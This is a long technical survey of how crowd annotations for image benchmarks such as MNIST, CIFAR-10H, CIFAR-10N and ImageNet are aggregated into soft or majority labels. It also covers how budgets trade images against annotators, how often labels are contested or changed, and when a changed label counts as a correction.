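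Softmax normalization avoids zeros by replacing each class's vote count $n_c$ with $e^{n_c}$ and dividing by the sum of these values. *Multi-View Knowledge Distillation from Crowd Annotations for Out-of-Domain Generalization* (Wright and Augenstein, 2022) compares it with other methods on four language tasks. The result depends on the number of votes as well as their proportions. With four votes for 7 and two for 1, the digit 7 gets a probability of 0.78, but with forty and twenty it gets almost 1. Softmax normalization is therefore a poor estimate of how people's labels for an image are distributed, though it may still be useful for training.

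Researchers can also train a model without averaging the annotators' answers. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) gave the model one annotator's answer per image in each pass over the data and a different one in the next. When the answers are drawn at random, the expected loss is the same as with the average. With 5 to 50 answers per CIFAR-10H image, their models matched the full human distributions slightly better than models trained on the averages.

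### How the digit study counts "unsure"

Since one person can accept several digits, Pavlovic and colleagues first turn each person's answers into a small distribution. Let $w_{jc}$ be 1 if annotator $j$ answers "yes" to digit $c$, $\lambda$ if the answer is "unsure", and 0 if it is "no". Each person's weights are divided by their sum, and the results are averaged over the annotators:

$$q_{jc} = \frac{w_{jc}}{\sum_k w_{jk}}, \qquad \hat p_c = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j q_{jc}.$$

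The equal weighting sets $\lambda = 1$ and the reduced weighting sets $\lambda = 0.5$. For the six people above, the digit 7 receives the following shares.

| Answers | Share for 7, equal weighting | Share for 7, reduced weighting |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to 7 only (three people) | 1 each | 1 each |
| "Yes" to 7, "unsure" about 1 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| "Unsure" about 1 and 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Yes" to 1 only | 0 | 0 |
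| Average of all six | 0.667 | 0.694 |

The remaining probability, 0.333 or 0.306, goes to 1, and the majority label is 7 in both cases.

Because each person's weights must sum to 1, counting "unsure" as half a "yes" changes the result only for people who gave both answers. The fifth annotator, who accepted neither digit, contributes as much as someone who firmly accepted both. A person who is unsure about 7 and rejects everything else gives 7 a full vote, whether "unsure" counts as half or in full. The soft labels therefore lose much of the doubt that the question format was designed to record. Pavlovic and colleagues report this doubt in separate measures, including the share of annotators who answered "unsure" at least once (two of six here).

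The two weightings rank images by spread in almost the same order, with a correlation between their entropies of 0.999 for the MNIST digits and 0.996 for the synthetic ones. They can still produce different majority labels. If four people accept 4 and are unsure about 9, while a fifth accepts only 9, the majority label is 9 under the equal weighting, with a share of 0.6, and 4 under the reduced weighting, with a share of 0.53. The second result seems more sensible, since four of the five people said "yes" only to 4.

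An annotator who answers "no" to all ten digits casts a full vote for an eleventh class, "not a digit". This keeps such answers in the data, but if that class gets the most votes, a ten-output classifier cannot match the majority label.

### Weighting annotators by their reliability

All of these methods give a careless annotator as much influence as a careful one. The usual remedy is a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they wanted to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers, and the model later became a standard crowdsourcing tool.

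The model assumes that every image has one true class, $y$. Each annotator $j$ has a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities $h_j(k \mid c)$ that this person answers $k$ when the true class is $c$. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) sets out the other assumptions: annotators behave the same way throughout, their answers depend on an image only through its true class, and their errors are independent of one another once that class is given. If $\pi_c$ is the share of images in class $c$, the probability of each class given the answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$ is

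$$P(y=c \mid a_1,\dots,a_m) = \frac{\pi_c \prod_j h_j(a_j \mid c)}{\sum_k \pi_k \prod_j h_j(a_j \mid k)}.$$

Neither the true classes nor the confusion matrices are known at the start, so the calculation alternates between estimating each. It can begin with the vote shares as a first guess at each image's class. It then estimates each person's confusion matrix by comparing their answers with the current guesses, updates the guesses using the new matrices, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

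Suppose each of the six annotators had to choose one digit, and four chose 7 and two chose 1. Suppose also that the two digits are equally common and that each annotator tells them apart correctly 90% of the time. Each vote for 7 then multiplies the odds of a 7 by $0.9/0.1 = 9$, and each vote for 1 divides them by 9. The final odds are $9^{4-2} = 81$ to 1, a probability of 0.988, whereas the share of votes for 7 is 0.667.

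If instead the four who chose 7 are right only 70% of the time and the other two 95%, the odds of a 7 fall to $(7/3)^4 / 19^2$, or about 0.08. The label becomes 1, with a probability of 0.92, even though the majority chose 7. The model is most useful in cases like this. Answers from people who click at random also cancel out of the formula, because they are equally likely whatever the true class is.

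The 0.988 in the first case is the probability that the true class is 7, not the share of people who see a 7. The calculation treats the two people who chose 1 as having made mistakes. With 51 annotators split 34 to 17, the odds in favor of 7 would be $9^{17}$ to 1, even though a third of the people see a 1. These probabilities are therefore unsuitable as a label distribution for anyone who wants to know how people divide over an image.

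*Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) points out that the model also has no term for the difficulty of an image. If a digit is hard for everybody, the model has to treat disagreement about it as several annotators happening to make errors on the same image. In the scheme of Chew and colleagues, Dawid and Skene's confusion matrices fall under lasting differences between annotators. A later model called GLAD adds a term for the difficulty of each item, but it still infers a single true label.

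Confusion matrices are also hard to estimate when each annotator labels few images. With $K$ classes, each matrix contains $K(K-1)$ free probabilities. That is 90 for ten digits, but an annotator in the digit study judged only about 70 images, roughly seven per digit. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the model would need 999,000 probabilities per person. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) identifies overfitting as a weakness of the model and proposes two variants to reduce it. For data like the digit study's, a plain average after attention checks seems safer.

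Wright and Augenstein also found no single best method for training. Labels from Dawid and Skene's model worked well for tagging parts of speech and detecting toxic comments, but much worse on two tasks with fewer than 1,000 training examples. Softmax normalization showed the opposite pattern. Combining the distributions from several methods gave the most consistent results. All four tasks involved text, so the ranking may differ for images.

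### How many votes each result needs

When 60% of people would call a digit a 7 and the rest a 1, the majority label is 7 in about 68% of panels of five and 93% of panels of 51, the same rates as in the earlier cat example. The first figure is the chance that at least three of the five choose 7:

$$10 \times 0.6^3 \times 0.4^2 + 5 \times 0.6^4 \times 0.4 + 0.6^5 = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683 .$$

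Almost a third of the panels of five would therefore produce the label 1 without anyone having made a mistake.

Estimating a label distribution has different requirements from choosing a majority label. The majority label depends only on which answer is ahead, which hardly affects the standard error of an answer's share. The table compares the distribution with the majority label, again for digits that everyone reads as either a 7 or a 1.

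| People who would say 7 | Votes for a 95% chance that the majority label is 7 | Votes for a standard error of 5 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 36 |
| 75% | 9 | 75 |
| 60% | about 65 | 96 |
| 52% | about 1,700 | 100 |

Three people are enough to find the most common label for a fairly clear digit, but too few to estimate well how clear it is. When people split almost evenly, a hundred of them measure the split well, but which label gets the majority is still close to a coin toss, and no panel of realistic size can settle it. If the most common label for such an image changes on re-annotation, the reason may only be that different people answered.

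Small panels are unanimous more often than large ones, so they also understate how spread out people's answers are. If the population is evenly divided and a researcher asks two people, they agree half the time, giving an entropy of 0, and disagree the other half, giving the true value of 1 bit. The average estimate is therefore 0.5 bits. For the 60–40 digit, the true entropy is 0.97 bits, but the average estimate is 0.66 bits with three votes, 0.80 with five and 0.96 with 51.

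Entropy computed from the estimated shares is too low on average, even though the shares themselves are unbiased. Overestimating the leading share lowers the entropy by more than an equally large underestimate raises it. Averaging over thousands of images does not remove the bias, because each image's estimated entropy tends to be too low.

For some purposes a simple correction is available. The chance that two randomly chosen people disagree about an image is $1 - \sum_c p_c^2$, and an unbiased estimate from $m$ votes is

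$$\hat D = \frac{m}{m-1}\left(1 - \sum_c \hat p_c^2\right).$$

$\hat D$ is the share of annotator pairs that disagree. If four annotators label an image 7 and two label it 1, 8 of the 15 pairs disagree, so $\hat D$ is 0.53, compared with 0.44 without the correction. The estimate for one image is still rough, but averages of $\hat D$, unlike averages of entropy, can be compared between collections with different numbers of annotators.

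### What happens when other people vote

These calculations assume that annotators answer independently and come from the same population. *Are Ground Truth Labels Reproducible?* (Wong, Paritosh and Bollacker, 2022) tested directly whether majority labels are reproducible. Wong and colleagues repeated nine of the ten checks in which Northcutt and colleagues had asked workers about suspicious test-set labels. Five new workers judged each item, and the researchers reduced each answer to whether it confirmed the benchmark's label.

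They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{1 - A_o}{1 - A_e},$$

where $A_o$ is the observed share of agreeing pairs and $A_e$ the share expected by chance. For majority labels, the pair consists of the verdict from the first study and the verdict from the repetition. On MNIST the two verdicts agreed for 86 of 100 digits. Chance alone would have produced about 70 agreements, so alpha is only 0.526.

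| Test set | Images | Alpha, original workers | Alpha, new workers | Alpha, two majority votes | Alpha, two majority votes by better-qualified workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 0.178 | 0.164 | 0.384 | 0.457 |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 2,500 | 0.245 | 0.231 | 0.387 | 0.668 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 0.290 | 0.244 | 0.428 | 0.777 |
| MNIST | 100 | 0.377 | 0.348 | 0.526 | 0.578 |
| Caltech-256 | 400 | 0.423 | 0.375 | 0.582 | 0.756 |
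| ImageNet | 5,440 | 0.474 | 0.224 | 0.435 | 0.444 |

Voting improved reliability on five of the six image sets, no matter which group of workers it was compared with. But every alpha between the first two majority votes was below 0.6, a common minimum in medical research. On the three text sets, where individual workers barely agreed beyond chance, the majority labels reached an alpha of only about 0.07.

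All the images had been flagged, so the figures do not describe the full benchmarks. For ImageNet, the original workers saw example pictures of each class, but Northcutt and colleagues had not published those pictures, and Wong and colleagues report repeating the task without them. The missing examples probably explain part of the fall in alpha from 0.474 to 0.224, and some of the changed ImageNet verdicts may reflect a harder task rather than a different set of people.

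For the last column, Wong and colleagues hired experienced workers, each with at least 100,000 completed tasks, and collected two five-person votes on each of 100 items from each test set. Reliability rose on all nine sets, and they conclude that voting cannot replace careful data collection. The evidence for this is uneven. The gain of 0.052 on MNIST amounts to a different vote outcome on one or two digits, and the gain on CIFAR-10 to a different outcome on about two photographs. The gains on QuickDraw and CIFAR-100 are too large to come from so few items. Higher agreement also does not guarantee a better estimate of what people in general see, because experienced workers may share habits that other people lack.

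An average of the same five votes is more reproducible than their majority label. One changed answer can reverse a 3–2 vote, while it moves the average by only 0.2. Wong and colleagues know of no formula that predicts the reliability of a majority vote, which is why they had to repeat the studies. For averages, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of $m$ votes from the reliability $\rho$ of one:

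$$R_m = \frac{m\rho}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With the original workers' alpha as $\rho$, five votes give 0.52 for CIFAR-10 and 0.75 for MNIST, well above the 0.384 and 0.526 of the majority labels. Reaching 0.8 on CIFAR-10 would take 19 of the original workers per image, or ten of the better-qualified workers, whose alpha there was 0.303.

### More images or more annotators

CIFAR-10H has roughly 50 annotators per image, which *CROWDLAB* (2022) describes as far more than most labeling budgets allow. A project with a fixed number of annotations must therefore choose between labeling many images and having several annotators label each of a few images.

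For an early large comparison, *Is one annotation enough?*, Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2022) assembled ten image collections with several annotations per image, including CIFAR-10H, photographs of plankton and pictures of injured turkeys. In each experiment they drew a limited number of annotations, used one of 20 methods to improve the resulting labels, and trained a fixed model on the improved labels. They then compared the model's predictions with the averaged human answers for other images.

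Median accuracy rose from about 55% at the smallest budget to 69% with one annotation per image, but only to about 72% with ten. One annotation per image was therefore nearly enough for accuracy, but not for the distribution. Schmarje and colleagues conclude that one annotation is not enough, mainly because a single class cannot represent ambiguity and encourages overconfident models. At the largest budget, none of the methods for improving labels beat the unmodified annotations.

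They also divided a budget averaging one annotation per image in four ways: one annotation on every image, two on half of them, five on a fifth, or ten on a tenth. Accuracy increased with the number of images covered. But a model trained on soft labels matched the human distributions more closely when fewer images had five or ten annotations each. They tested this with only one family of methods, and some of the collections had few annotations per image. The seafloor photographs averaged 4.5 each, so a draw of ten had to repeat the same people's answers.

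Simple statistics explain why covering more images usually helps. Suppose that the aim is an average over a large benchmark, such as the share of answers that match the original labels. With $n$ randomly chosen images, $m$ independent annotators on each and a total of $B = nm$ answers, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm} = \frac{m\,\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}{B},$$

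where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between images and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between annotators of the same image. For a fixed $B$, the variance grows with $m$, so one annotator per image is best. To measure disagreement, a researcher needs at least two.

Later studies, mostly outside image classification, fit this pattern. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating every document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), crowd workers judged explanations of what parts of a neural network respond to, and one or two raters per input gave the smallest error for most budgets. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) predicted how whole panels would answer in collections labeled for emotion. Spreading the budget over more items did better in all 15 settings, significantly so in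 14.

The formula assumes that each image has different annotators. If the same people label many images, their habits do not average out as more images are added. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for these habits in calculating how to compare two systems reliably. By one measure, the best number of raters per item rose with this change from 9 to 20 for toxic comments and from 40 to 100 for a collection of chatbot conversations.

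The number of annotators needed also depends on which property of the distribution matters. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained language models on 3 to 100 human answers per item. With ten answers per item, the models achieved 87% to 95% of the possible improvement in how closely they matched the human distributions. They needed 20 to 50 answers per item to learn which items people disagreed about. Kohli expects the pattern to hold in other settings, but not the exact numbers.

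A budget need not give every image the same number of annotators. If a benchmark has groups $h$ with shares $W_h$, and answers within a group have a standard deviation of $S_h$, the classical rule for estimating an overall average from $L$ answers is Neyman allocation:

$$n_h = L\,\frac{W_h S_h}{\sum_j W_j S_j}.$$

If 90% of images are easy, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 10% are contested, with a standard deviation of 0.45, the contested images get a third of the answers. The deviations are unknown beforehand, so *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) estimated them from a model's judgments. On one collection of human preferences, using these estimates reduced the mean squared error by only 3% with one model and 7% with another.

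Another option is to keep asking people about an image until the label seems certain. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) used such a rule to label about 50% more images with the same number of answers in one setting and 23% more in another. The rule suits majority labels but distorts label distributions, because it stops early on images where the first few people happen to agree. If 60% of people call a digit a 7, the first three answers are identical 28% of the time, and a rule that stopped there would record the image as unanimous.

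## How often people disagree and how often the majority label changes

Re-annotating a benchmark shows what share of its images are contested and what share have a mode shift. An image is contested if its annotators did not all give the same answer, and it has a mode shift if their most common answer differs from the benchmark's original label. Suppose a photograph's original label is "cat". If 49 of 50 annotators answer "cat" and one answers "dog", the photograph is contested but has no mode shift. If all 50 answer "dog", it has a mode shift even though the annotators agreed with each other.

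The table gives both rates for four collections in which several people judged each image. For CIFAR-10H, the share of contested images comes from *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026), and the majority-label changes come from *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026). *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues) introduced CIFAR-10N, which has three new labels for every CIFAR-10 training image.

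| Collection | Images | Answers for each image | Contested | Mode shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit study, MNIST | 3,045, chosen by difficulty | yes, no or unsure for each digit, about 6 people | 39.63% | about 3% |
| Digit study, Ambiguous-MNIST | 2,484, chosen by difficulty | yes, no or unsure for each digit, about 6 people | 80.52% | about 33% |
| CIFAR-10H | all 10,000 test images | one class each, about 51 people | 64.4% | 0.8% |
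| CIFAR-10N | all 50,000 training images | one class each, 3 people | 39.7% | 9.0% |

In every collection, the images that annotators disagree about far outnumber those whose majority label changes. Comparing the rows is risky because the samples, questions and numbers of annotators all differ.

### Handwritten and synthetic digits

Pavlovic and colleagues count a digit as unanimous if its combined label gives one class all the probability, and as contested otherwise. A single annotator can make an image contested by accepting the 4 that everyone else sees but also being unsure whether it is a 9. An annotator who is unsure only about the 4 does not, because no other class gets any probability. By this rule, about 1,200 of the MNIST digits and 2,000 of the synthetic ones were contested.

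On average, 14.2% of the people who judged an MNIST digit answered "unsure" at least once, compared with 41.8% for a synthetic digit. People also tended to take longer over images that drew more "unsure" answers (rank correlations of 0.40 and 0.49), a pattern that stray clicks alone would not produce.

Krippendorff's alpha is 0.973 for the MNIST digits and 0.835 for the synthetic ones. These values seem high for sets with so many contested images because Pavlovic and colleagues calculated alpha only from answers that named exactly one digit. They left out answers that named several because the data don't show which of those digits the annotator considered more likely. For example, if three of six people accept only 4 and the other three accept both 4 and 9, the label distribution is 75% for 4 and 25% for 9, but alpha uses only the first three answers, which agree perfectly.

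As a rough calculation, suppose the ten digits are equally common, so that two unrelated answers differ 90% of the time. An alpha of 0.973 then means that about $0.027 \times 0.9 = 2.4\%$ of the pairs of single-digit answers to the same image disagree. Even if only one person in six names a different digit, 5 of the 15 pairs disagree, or 33%, so at most about 7% of the MNIST images can contain conflicting single-digit answers. At least four-fifths of the contested images must therefore be contested only because somebody accepted several digits or none. For the synthetic digits, the same calculation allows conflicting single-digit answers on at most 45% of images, although 80.52% are contested. Pavlovic and colleagues warn that alpha understates disagreement on the most contested images.

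A mode shift also means something different in the two sets. For an MNIST digit, it means that readers mostly saw a different numeral from the one NIST had recorded. For a synthetic digit, the original label is the class that a classifier gave the highest probability. If the classifier gave the two blended digits nearly equal probabilities, a slight difference in how people see the image is enough to change the label. This probably explains part of the 33%.

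But some synthetic labels changed even though every annotator agreed. On the unanimous test images, a LeNet trained on the human soft labels matched the original labels 80.2% of the time and the new ones 96.5% of the time. The old and new labels must therefore differ on at least 16.3% of these images. They can differ on at most $200\% - 80.2\% - 96.5\% = 23.3\%$, because one prediction cannot match two different labels. These limits are hard to reconcile with Pavlovic and colleagues' statement that most of the unanimous synthetic images needed a new top class. On unanimous MNIST test digits, every model scored the same with the old and new labels, so the MNIST label changes were almost certainly confined to digits that annotators disagreed on.

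### Why 3% is not a rate for MNIST

Roughly 100 of the 3,045 MNIST digits changed labels. The 3% figure corresponds to about 91 digits. Pavlovic and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance much as alpha does. Kappa between the old and new labels is 0.957, which implies that about 3.9% of them changed, or 118 digits. The two estimates may differ because of digits for which "not a digit" won the vote, which made up less than 1% of the data.

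The sample covers only 4.3% of MNIST's 70,000 images and heavily over-represents difficult digits. A hundred changed labels are about 0.15% of the full collection. This is a minimum, because nobody in the study looked at the other 67,000 images, and some of their labels would presumably change too. The rate for all of MNIST is probably well below 3%, since most of the images left out are easy. Only about six people judged each digit, so another panel might not reproduce some of the changes.

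ImageNet gives an idea of how much this kind of selection can raise a rate. Using ReImageNet, Guo found that 11.1% of all validation images had a wrong label. The share rose to 28% among images that a ResNet-50, a standard classifier, got wrong, and to 61% among those that 66 classifiers all got wrong. The digit study used a similar filter to select its hard group.

### CIFAR-10 with fifty answers and with three

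In CIFAR-10H, Singh and Pakrashi found 3,565 unanimous photographs and 6,435 contested ones. With about 51 annotators, this says little about how ambiguous the photographs are. If every person had a 2% chance of clicking a wrong class, whatever the picture showed, the contested share would be

$$1 - 0.98^{51} \approx 64\%,$$

almost exactly the observed figure. The answers themselves show that slips are not the whole explanation. The second most common answers form related pairs, such as deer with horse and cat with dog, and disagreement is greatest for deer and cats.

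Singh and Pakrashi also examined FER+, a set of face images that people labeled by emotion. Of its test images, 72.0% were contested, only slightly more than in CIFAR-10H, although each face had at most ten votes. But the average entropy was more than three times as high (0.247 against 0.075, where 1 means an even spread over all classes). People disagreed much more about emotions than about the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10H, and the share of contested images barely reflects this difference.

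A more informative measure comes from Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*. If $p_\ell$ is the share of votes for the original label $\ell$, an image's label uncertainty is

$$u = 1 - p_\ell + \max_{c \neq \ell} p_c .$$

A photograph's disagreement score is 0 when everyone chooses the original label, 1 when another class ties with it, and 2 when everyone chooses the same other class. A score above 1 is a mode shift, meaning another class received more votes than the original label. More than 80% of the CIFAR-10H photographs score below 0.1. With 51 votes per photograph, that means at most four people chose a different label. About 36% of the photographs had no disagreement, so on more than two-thirds of the contested ones, no more than about four people departed from the original label.

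The share of "ambiguous" photographs in CIFAR-10H therefore depends heavily on the threshold. It is 64% if one dissenting vote is enough, and 8.9% at the entropy threshold of 0.25 that Collins and colleagues used to select images. About 2% have a label uncertainty above 0.7, which means the original label led by less than 30 percentage points or was behind. The 0.8% with a mode shift is about 80 photographs.

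CIFAR-10N gives a much higher rate of changed labels. Wei and colleagues call the original CIFAR-10 labels clean and describe any departure from them as noise. They report these rates:

| Label taken from the three answers | Share that differs from the original label |
|---|---|
| One answer, in three separate sets | 17.23%, 17.64% and 18.12% |
| The most common answer, or a random one if all three differ | 9.03% |
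| A differing answer wherever there is one | 40.21% |

The combined label differed from the original label on 9.03% of the images, more than ten times the rate for CIFAR-10H. On about another 31%, at least one worker disagreed with the original label, but the combined label still matched it.

If at least one worker's answer differed from the original label on 40.21% of the images, all three workers chose the original label on the other 59.79%. But all three gave the same answer on 60.27%, so they must have agreed on a different class for the extra 0.48%, about 240 photographs. These images have a mode shift without being contested.

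Majority votes in CIFAR-10N are less reliable than those in CIFAR-10H partly because they come from three people rather than 51, but the individual answers also matched the original labels less often. The average label uncertainty in CIFAR-10H is below 0.1, so fewer than one answer in ten differed from the original label, compared with almost 18% in CIFAR-10N. The images are different, but both sets come from the same collection process, so the working conditions are a more likely cause. For CIFAR-10N, Wei and colleagues paid three cents for ten images, plus a bonus for workers who submitted more than the average. They blocked people whose answers followed a fixed pattern but did not check answers against known labels, whereas Peterson and colleagues used obvious images as attention checks for CIFAR-10H. Some of the confusion in CIFAR-10N was still systematic, since workers confused trucks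 and automobiles about 25% to 30% of the time, far more often than other pairs.

Wei and colleagues also collected CIFAR-100N, new labels for a related set of 50,000 small photographs in 100 classes. Workers first chose one of 20 broad groups and then a class within it. Judged again by the original labels, they chose the wrong group for 25.60% of the images and the wrong class for 40.20%. Only one person labeled each image, so CIFAR-100N has no combined labels and cannot show which images people disagree on. For photographs originally labeled "pine tree", "shrew" and "streetcar", the workers' most frequent answer was a different class. These results describe whole classes and do not establish how a panel would label any one photograph.

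Calling these disagreements noise assumes that the original label is right. That is often reasonable when a worker cannot tell a shrew from a mouse, but it means the rates measure how often people disagree with CIFAR's labels, not how often those labels are wrong.

### Errors among flagged labels

Northcutt and colleagues instead looked for mistakes in the original labels. They counted a flagged label as an error if fewer than three of five workers saw the labeled class in the image. An error counts as a mode shift only if a majority chose the algorithm's proposed class.

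| Test set | Images | Flagged | Errors | Errors as a share of all images | Majority for the proposed class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% | 18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% | 318 |
| ImageNet validation | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% | 1,428 |

Their estimates for the other image collections are 1.54% in Caltech-256 and 10.12% in QuickDraw, which contains sketches. The estimates range from 1.09% to 3.90% for the three text collections and are 1.35% for the audio collection. The average over all ten collections is 3.3%.

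An "error" here often means that people could not agree. For 32 of the 54 CIFAR-10 errors, there was no majority answer. Of the 15 MNIST errors, two had no majority answer, three had a majority for neither the original digit nor the proposed one, and ten had a majority for the proposed digit.

The 0.15% for MNIST matches the floor from the digit study only by coincidence. It is the share of the 10,000 test images with failed labels, while the floor is the minimum share of all 70,000 images whose majority label changed.

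Northcutt and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds because, for this count, no one checked the images the algorithm didn't flag. On CIFAR-10, the search found 18 photographs with a majority for another class, whereas CIFAR-10H has about 80 mode shifts, which suggests that such a search can miss many. The gap partly reflects a difference in task, since Northcutt's workers saw example images of both classes and answered a different question. The algorithm also flags images that people find clear. When Zhang and Evans applied the same technique to CIFAR-10, more than 30% of the flagged photographs were ones for which every CIFAR-10H annotator had chosen the original label.

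### ImageNet

Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so the dataset requires a different kind of count. For ReImageNet, Volkov and colleagues sorted the 50,000 validation images by how many ImageNet classes they found in each and whether the original label was among them. They treated near-identical classes, such as "laptop" and "notebook computer", as one class.

| Classes found in the image | Original label among them | Original label not among them |
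|---|---|---|
| One | 28,685 (57.4%) | 2,763 (5.5%) |
| Several | 15,279 (30.6%) | 1,387 (2.8%) |
| None | – | 1,886 (3.8%) |

The right-hand column adds up to 6,036 images, which is the roughly 12% of labels that Volkov and colleagues report as wrong. This includes the 3.8% of images with no valid ImageNet class. The other wrong labels make up 8.3% of all images.

In 33.3% of the validation images, more than one class is correct. The original label is one of the correct classes in more than nine out of ten of these images, so it is incomplete rather than wrong. Only 57.4% of all the images fit the benchmark's basic assumption that each image has one valid class and that the label names it.

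Earlier relabelings found fewer multi-label images: 14.9% in ReaL, 18.3% in another project and 21.6% in the sample that Tsipras and colleagues studied. Volkov and colleagues also list 11.0% for Northcutt and colleagues, but this equals 597 multi-label images out of the 5,440 that the algorithm flagged, so it is not an estimate for ImageNet as a whole.

In these ImageNet figures, a label counts as correct if its class is present in the image, even if most people would name another object first. None of the figures therefore measures how often people disagree or how often the majority label changes.

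### Two relabelings of the same photographs

Guo used the ReImageNet annotations and found that 11.1% of labels were wrong, compared with 12% in Volkov and colleagues' count. Guo applied nearly the same rule, under which a label is wrong if neither its class nor an equivalent one is among the objects in the image, or if the image shows no ImageNet class. But Guo first excluded the 2% of images where annotators had marked an annotation as unsure. Of the remaining 48,912 images, 5,410 had a wrong label. If nothing else differs between the two counts, 626 of the 1,088 excluded images were among the 6,036 that Volkov and colleagues counted as wrong, a far higher rate than among the rest.

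Guo used a corresponding rule and found that 15.7% of the labels were wrong according to ReaL. This table compares the two relabelings on the 48,912 images that ReImageNet's annotators were sure about.

| | Right according to ReaL | Wrong according to ReaL |
|---|---|---|
| Right according to ReImageNet | 39,054 | 4,448 |
| Wrong according to ReImageNet | 2,402 | 3,008 |

On these images ReaL's error rate is 15.2%, slightly below the 15.7%, probably because the higher figure includes images that the table leaves out.

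The two relabelings agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of the images. This sounds better than it is, because most labels are right according to both. If the verdicts were unrelated but had the same overall error rates, they would still agree on 77% of the images:

$$0.889 \times 0.848 + 0.111 \times 0.152 \approx 0.77 .$$

The agreement between the two relabelings, corrected for chance, is only about 0.39, where 1 is perfect. Together they mark 9,858 of the original labels as wrong, but they agree on only 3,008 of these, or 31%. The overall error rates they find are therefore much more similar than the sets of labels they mark as wrong.

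Guo attributes ReaL's higher rate mainly to the 6% of images where its raters accepted none of the classes proposed by models. ReImageNet's annotators were not limited to such proposals, and the more objects they recorded, the more likely they were to include the original label. Exhaustive annotation therefore tends to find more multi-label images and fewer wrong labels.

Label error rates for ImageNet do not carry over to benchmarks derived from it. About half of ImageNet-Hard consists of ImageNet images that a strong model misclassified in all 324 crops. Guo found that 32% of these images had no correct label among the benchmark's accepted answers. ImageNet-A is a set of web photographs that an earlier classifier misclassified. One annotator reviewed 200 of them and found wrong labels on 10% of the 140 that could be judged. The other 60 were too unclear, so the true share in that sample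 could be anywhere from 7% to 37%. Volkov and colleagues estimated from the predictions of two models that at least 433 (5.8%) of ImageNet-A's 7,500 labels are wrong.

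## Deciding whether a changed label is a correction

When re-annotation changes an image's majority label, the new label has more votes, but it is a correction only if votes determine which label is right. Depending on the benchmark, the right label may instead be what a person meant to write, the species of an animal, or whatever fits the definition of a class. Plank raises the same issue about annotation in general, asking which standard labels must follow to count as reliable.

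### What the writer meant and what readers see

Pavlovic and colleagues give the example of a digit that its writer meant as a 7 but most readers see as a 1. The original label of 7 is right if the label should record the writer's intent, but wrong if it should record what most readers see.

If a sender writes a 7 that most people would read as a 1, a program that reads postal codes should still output 7, because sorting the letter under 1 sends it to the wrong place. A program that predicts how people will read a digit, perhaps to warn someone that a number on a form is unclear, should output 1.

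Even a perfect postal program and a perfect model of human reading would give different answers. Suppose ten people make almost identical marks, seven of them meaning a 7 and three a 1, while eight out of ten readers see a 1. The postal program should answer 7, which is right seven times out of ten. The model of human reading should give 1 a probability of 0.8. If developers retrained the postal program on the readers' majority label, it would answer 1 and be right only three times out of ten.

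Annotators' votes are evidence of what a writer intended, because readers usually recognize what a writer meant. The writer's other digits are better evidence. In MNIST, each writer's form contains several examples of every digit, so a researcher could compare a doubtful 7 with the same person's other sevens and ones. The original label alone doesn't prove intent, because writers sometimes copied the wrong character.

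Pavlovic and colleagues say they aim to add to the original labels, not overturn them. But they also attribute part of the models' accuracy to "fixing label misalignment" and warn against fitting the noise in "original mislabelings". The first description fits the evidence better, because their annotators could report how a digit looked but not what its writer meant. The changed MNIST labels are therefore corrections only for someone who wants to know how people read the digits.

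### Digits that nobody wrote

Each image in Ambiguous-MNIST is a synthetic blend of two digits, labelled by a classifier trained on MNIST, so there is no writer whose intent could determine whether a changed label is a correction.

The mixing ratio of a blended image does not determine its correct label either. A blend that is 60% of a 4 and 40% of a 9 may not look more like a 4. Pavlovic and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people did not perceive blended images according to their mixing ratios.

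The classifier's label therefore records how one model applies MNIST's classes to unfamiliar shapes, and the vote records how about six people read them. Neither can settle which digit a shape is, as the writer's intention does for a handwritten digit. The 33% of synthetic labels that changed is thus the rate at which the classifier and the vote disagree, not an error rate. The vote is still the better label for studying human reading, particularly where all the annotators agreed.

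### Species, experts and crowds

For animals in ImageNet, whether a changed label is a correction depends on biological fact, not on how many annotators agree. Volkov and colleagues changed the label of one validation photograph from "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder", a rattlesnake of the North American deserts. The two species evolved such similar features that non-experts can hardly tell them apart. A reverse image search traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist based in Utah. Under ImageNet's original procedure, a majority of crowd workers had presumably confirmed the wrong species.

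A larger crowd would make this worse. Suppose people have to choose between the two snakes, and each has a 40% chance of recognizing a sidewinder. A majority vote among five people is then right 32% of the time, and among 51 people only 7%. If nearly everybody makes the same mistake, the votes show almost no disagreement, so the label distribution doesn't reveal the problem.

The photograph's origin is good evidence but not proof, since a biologist in Utah could photograph an African snake in a zoo. A visible rattle would be stronger evidence.

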